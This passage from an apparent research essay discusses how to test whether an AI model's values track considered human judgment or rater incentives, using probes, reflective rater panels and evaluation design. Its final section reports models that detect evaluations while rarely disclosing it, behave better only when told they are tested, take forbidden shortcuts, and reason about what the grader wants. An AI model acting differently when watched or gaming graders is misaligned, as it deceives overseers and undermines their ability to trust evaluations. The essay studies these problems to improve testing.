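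To test value judgments, researchers could train one probe on raters' paid choices and another on considered verdicts, using replies on which the two differ. They would then try to suppress the direction each probe finds without disturbing the other. If suppressing the paid-choice direction reverses the model's answer about the feeding tube, while the considered-verdict probe's reading stays the same, the answer depended on approval. If the answer changes only when they suppress the considered-verdict direction, it depended on something closer to considered judgment.

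A model may not represent approval and rightness as two separate directions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested a similar question for two kinds of sycophancy, giving in on a fact and giving in on an opinion. They trained a probe on each kind and tried it on the other. In a Gemma model the probes still worked well, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.91, and the two steering directions were nearly the same (a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means identical). In a Llama model the AUCs fell to 0.61 and 0.70, and the similarity was −0.11. Approval and rightness might likewise be separate in one company's model and merged in another's, in which case a result for one model wouldn't carry over to the rest. Baez and colleagues warn that their probes may partly detect accidental differences between the two sets of examples.

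Liga and colleagues show that a label such as "right" could easily mislead. They studied 14 open models of up to 14 billion parameters and looked for the components that determine whether "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" continues with "justified" or "wrong". In every model, the attention heads that mattered played much the same role in judgments about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. Most of the features that had seemed to represent morality were responding to the word "morally". A direction that researchers had named "this is right" might therefore represent "this is good in some way", or the presence of a word. Approval by raters is also an evaluation, and the same heads could process it.

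Some information specific to morality remains. When Liga and colleagues asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned, the models ranked the annotators' category first 81–92% of the time. Removing the direction that carried this information weakened moral preferences by 2–11% in seven of the eight models tested that way. The effect is small, so a test that depended on it would need a lot of data.

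Other studies differ on how much moral structure can be found in a model's activations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports highly separable directions for different moral concerns. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), the best linear probe of a model's activations explained only 26% of the variation in people's full moral categorisation of a case. The two findings may be compatible, since it is easier to tell a clear case of cruelty from a clear case of disloyalty than to reproduce how people divide one messy case among ten categories. The second study also found that base and fine-tuned versions of a model were organised in similar ways, which is some evidence that training after the base stage does little to reorganise these representations.

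A probe for rightness also needs examples that someone has already labelled as right. Even if the labels come from people who thought carefully, the probe can find at most a representation of what such people conclude, which may differ from what is in fact right.

### Standards that can replace an answer key

A critic could object that any test that needs a considered verdict assumes a correct answer, and that questions about values have none. The contract lottery avoids this objection because it measures only whether labels change with pay.

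The most promising substitute is what raters conclude after reflection. Before choosing again, a rater would read about the medicine, talk to families, and hear the best case for each reply from people who believe it. Her payment for the second choice wouldn't depend on her answer. She would choose a third time a month later to check whether her view had settled.

The rater should reflect without a chatbot's help. Henselmans and colleagues cite research in which frontier models were more persuasive in live exchanges than expert human debaters who had prepared and had a financial incentive to win. If the model under test helps form the rater's considered verdicts, its agreement with them is weak evidence that its values track more than incentives.

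Researchers can check the standard by applying it to raters working under different contracts. Suppose 70% of the raters audited for bluntness initially choose B, compared with 40% of unaudited raters, and about half of each group chooses B after reflection. Reflection would then have removed the 30-point difference that the audits caused. If the difference persists, the raters may not have reflected enough, or the audits may have changed what they value, and the standard doesn't provide a way to distinguish these explanations.

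If raters are still evenly split after reflection, the split itself is a usable target. A chatbot that recommends B 98% of the time misrepresents that split, even though half the raters agree with the recommendation. A model that explained why careful people differ would do better.

Someone who wants learned values to track what is actually right can object that whole societies have reflected on their values and still been wrong. That is true, and no experiment on raters will answer the objection. These tests can show at most that learned values track raters' considered values.

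Henselmans and colleagues propose their critical questions as a different standard. But they deliberately let a utilitarian argument and a duty-based one score equally well, so the questions can't determine whether Reply A or Reply B is better if each has a good defence. The questions work better as a minimum requirement than as a replacement for considered verdicts.

Their paper also draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished reasoning by oneself from justifying a decision to people who are affected by it and can reply. Raters usually have no personal connection to the cases they judge. A panel that included relatives and nurses of people with dementia would be harder to recruit, but it could raise objections that a conscientious outsider might never think of.

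### Models that suspect a test

Models now often suspect that they are being tested, which makes their answers harder to interpret. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, warns that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that considers this possibility may not conclude that it is true, and it may also not disclose its suspicion. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

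How models behave in a test depends on what they think the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in a safety test and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective or a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a test of whether models respect warnings. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they had guessed this purpose, and in 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

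Newer models may be more sensitive to being told that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line telling a model that its environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single environment.

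This matters most for the tests that rely on a model's answers. A model might infer that the experimenters want its verdict to stay the same when they reorder the paragraphs, and keep it the same only during the experiment. It would then appear to track what matters while responding to the evaluator. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described models that reason explicitly about "what the grader wants", which is similar to what proponents of the incentive account suspect raters of doing. A reward model that only outputs a score for a reply has less opportunity to do this, so the contract lottery is less vulnerable to this problem.

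Researchers could tell the model in half the conversations that the evaluators value directness, and in the other half caution. If its verdict about the feeding tube tracks considered values, it should be the same in both. They could also suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and ask again. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but that Anthropic gave little indication of how far, or in which direction, it changed the model's behaviour. Asking the same question with and without the awareness would measure the size and direction of that change.

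Real conversations give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking conversations from actual use, removing identifying details, and having different models continue from the same point. When an agent uses tools, the simulated results can still reveal that the setting is artificial, but a conversation about a feeding tube may need no tools, so the method should suit value questions better than it suits coding. OpenAI also found that models with better scores in its safety test tended to behave better in real use, even though the scores were too low. If value tests behave similarly, they could show which of two models follows considered judgment more closely before they can show how closely either does.
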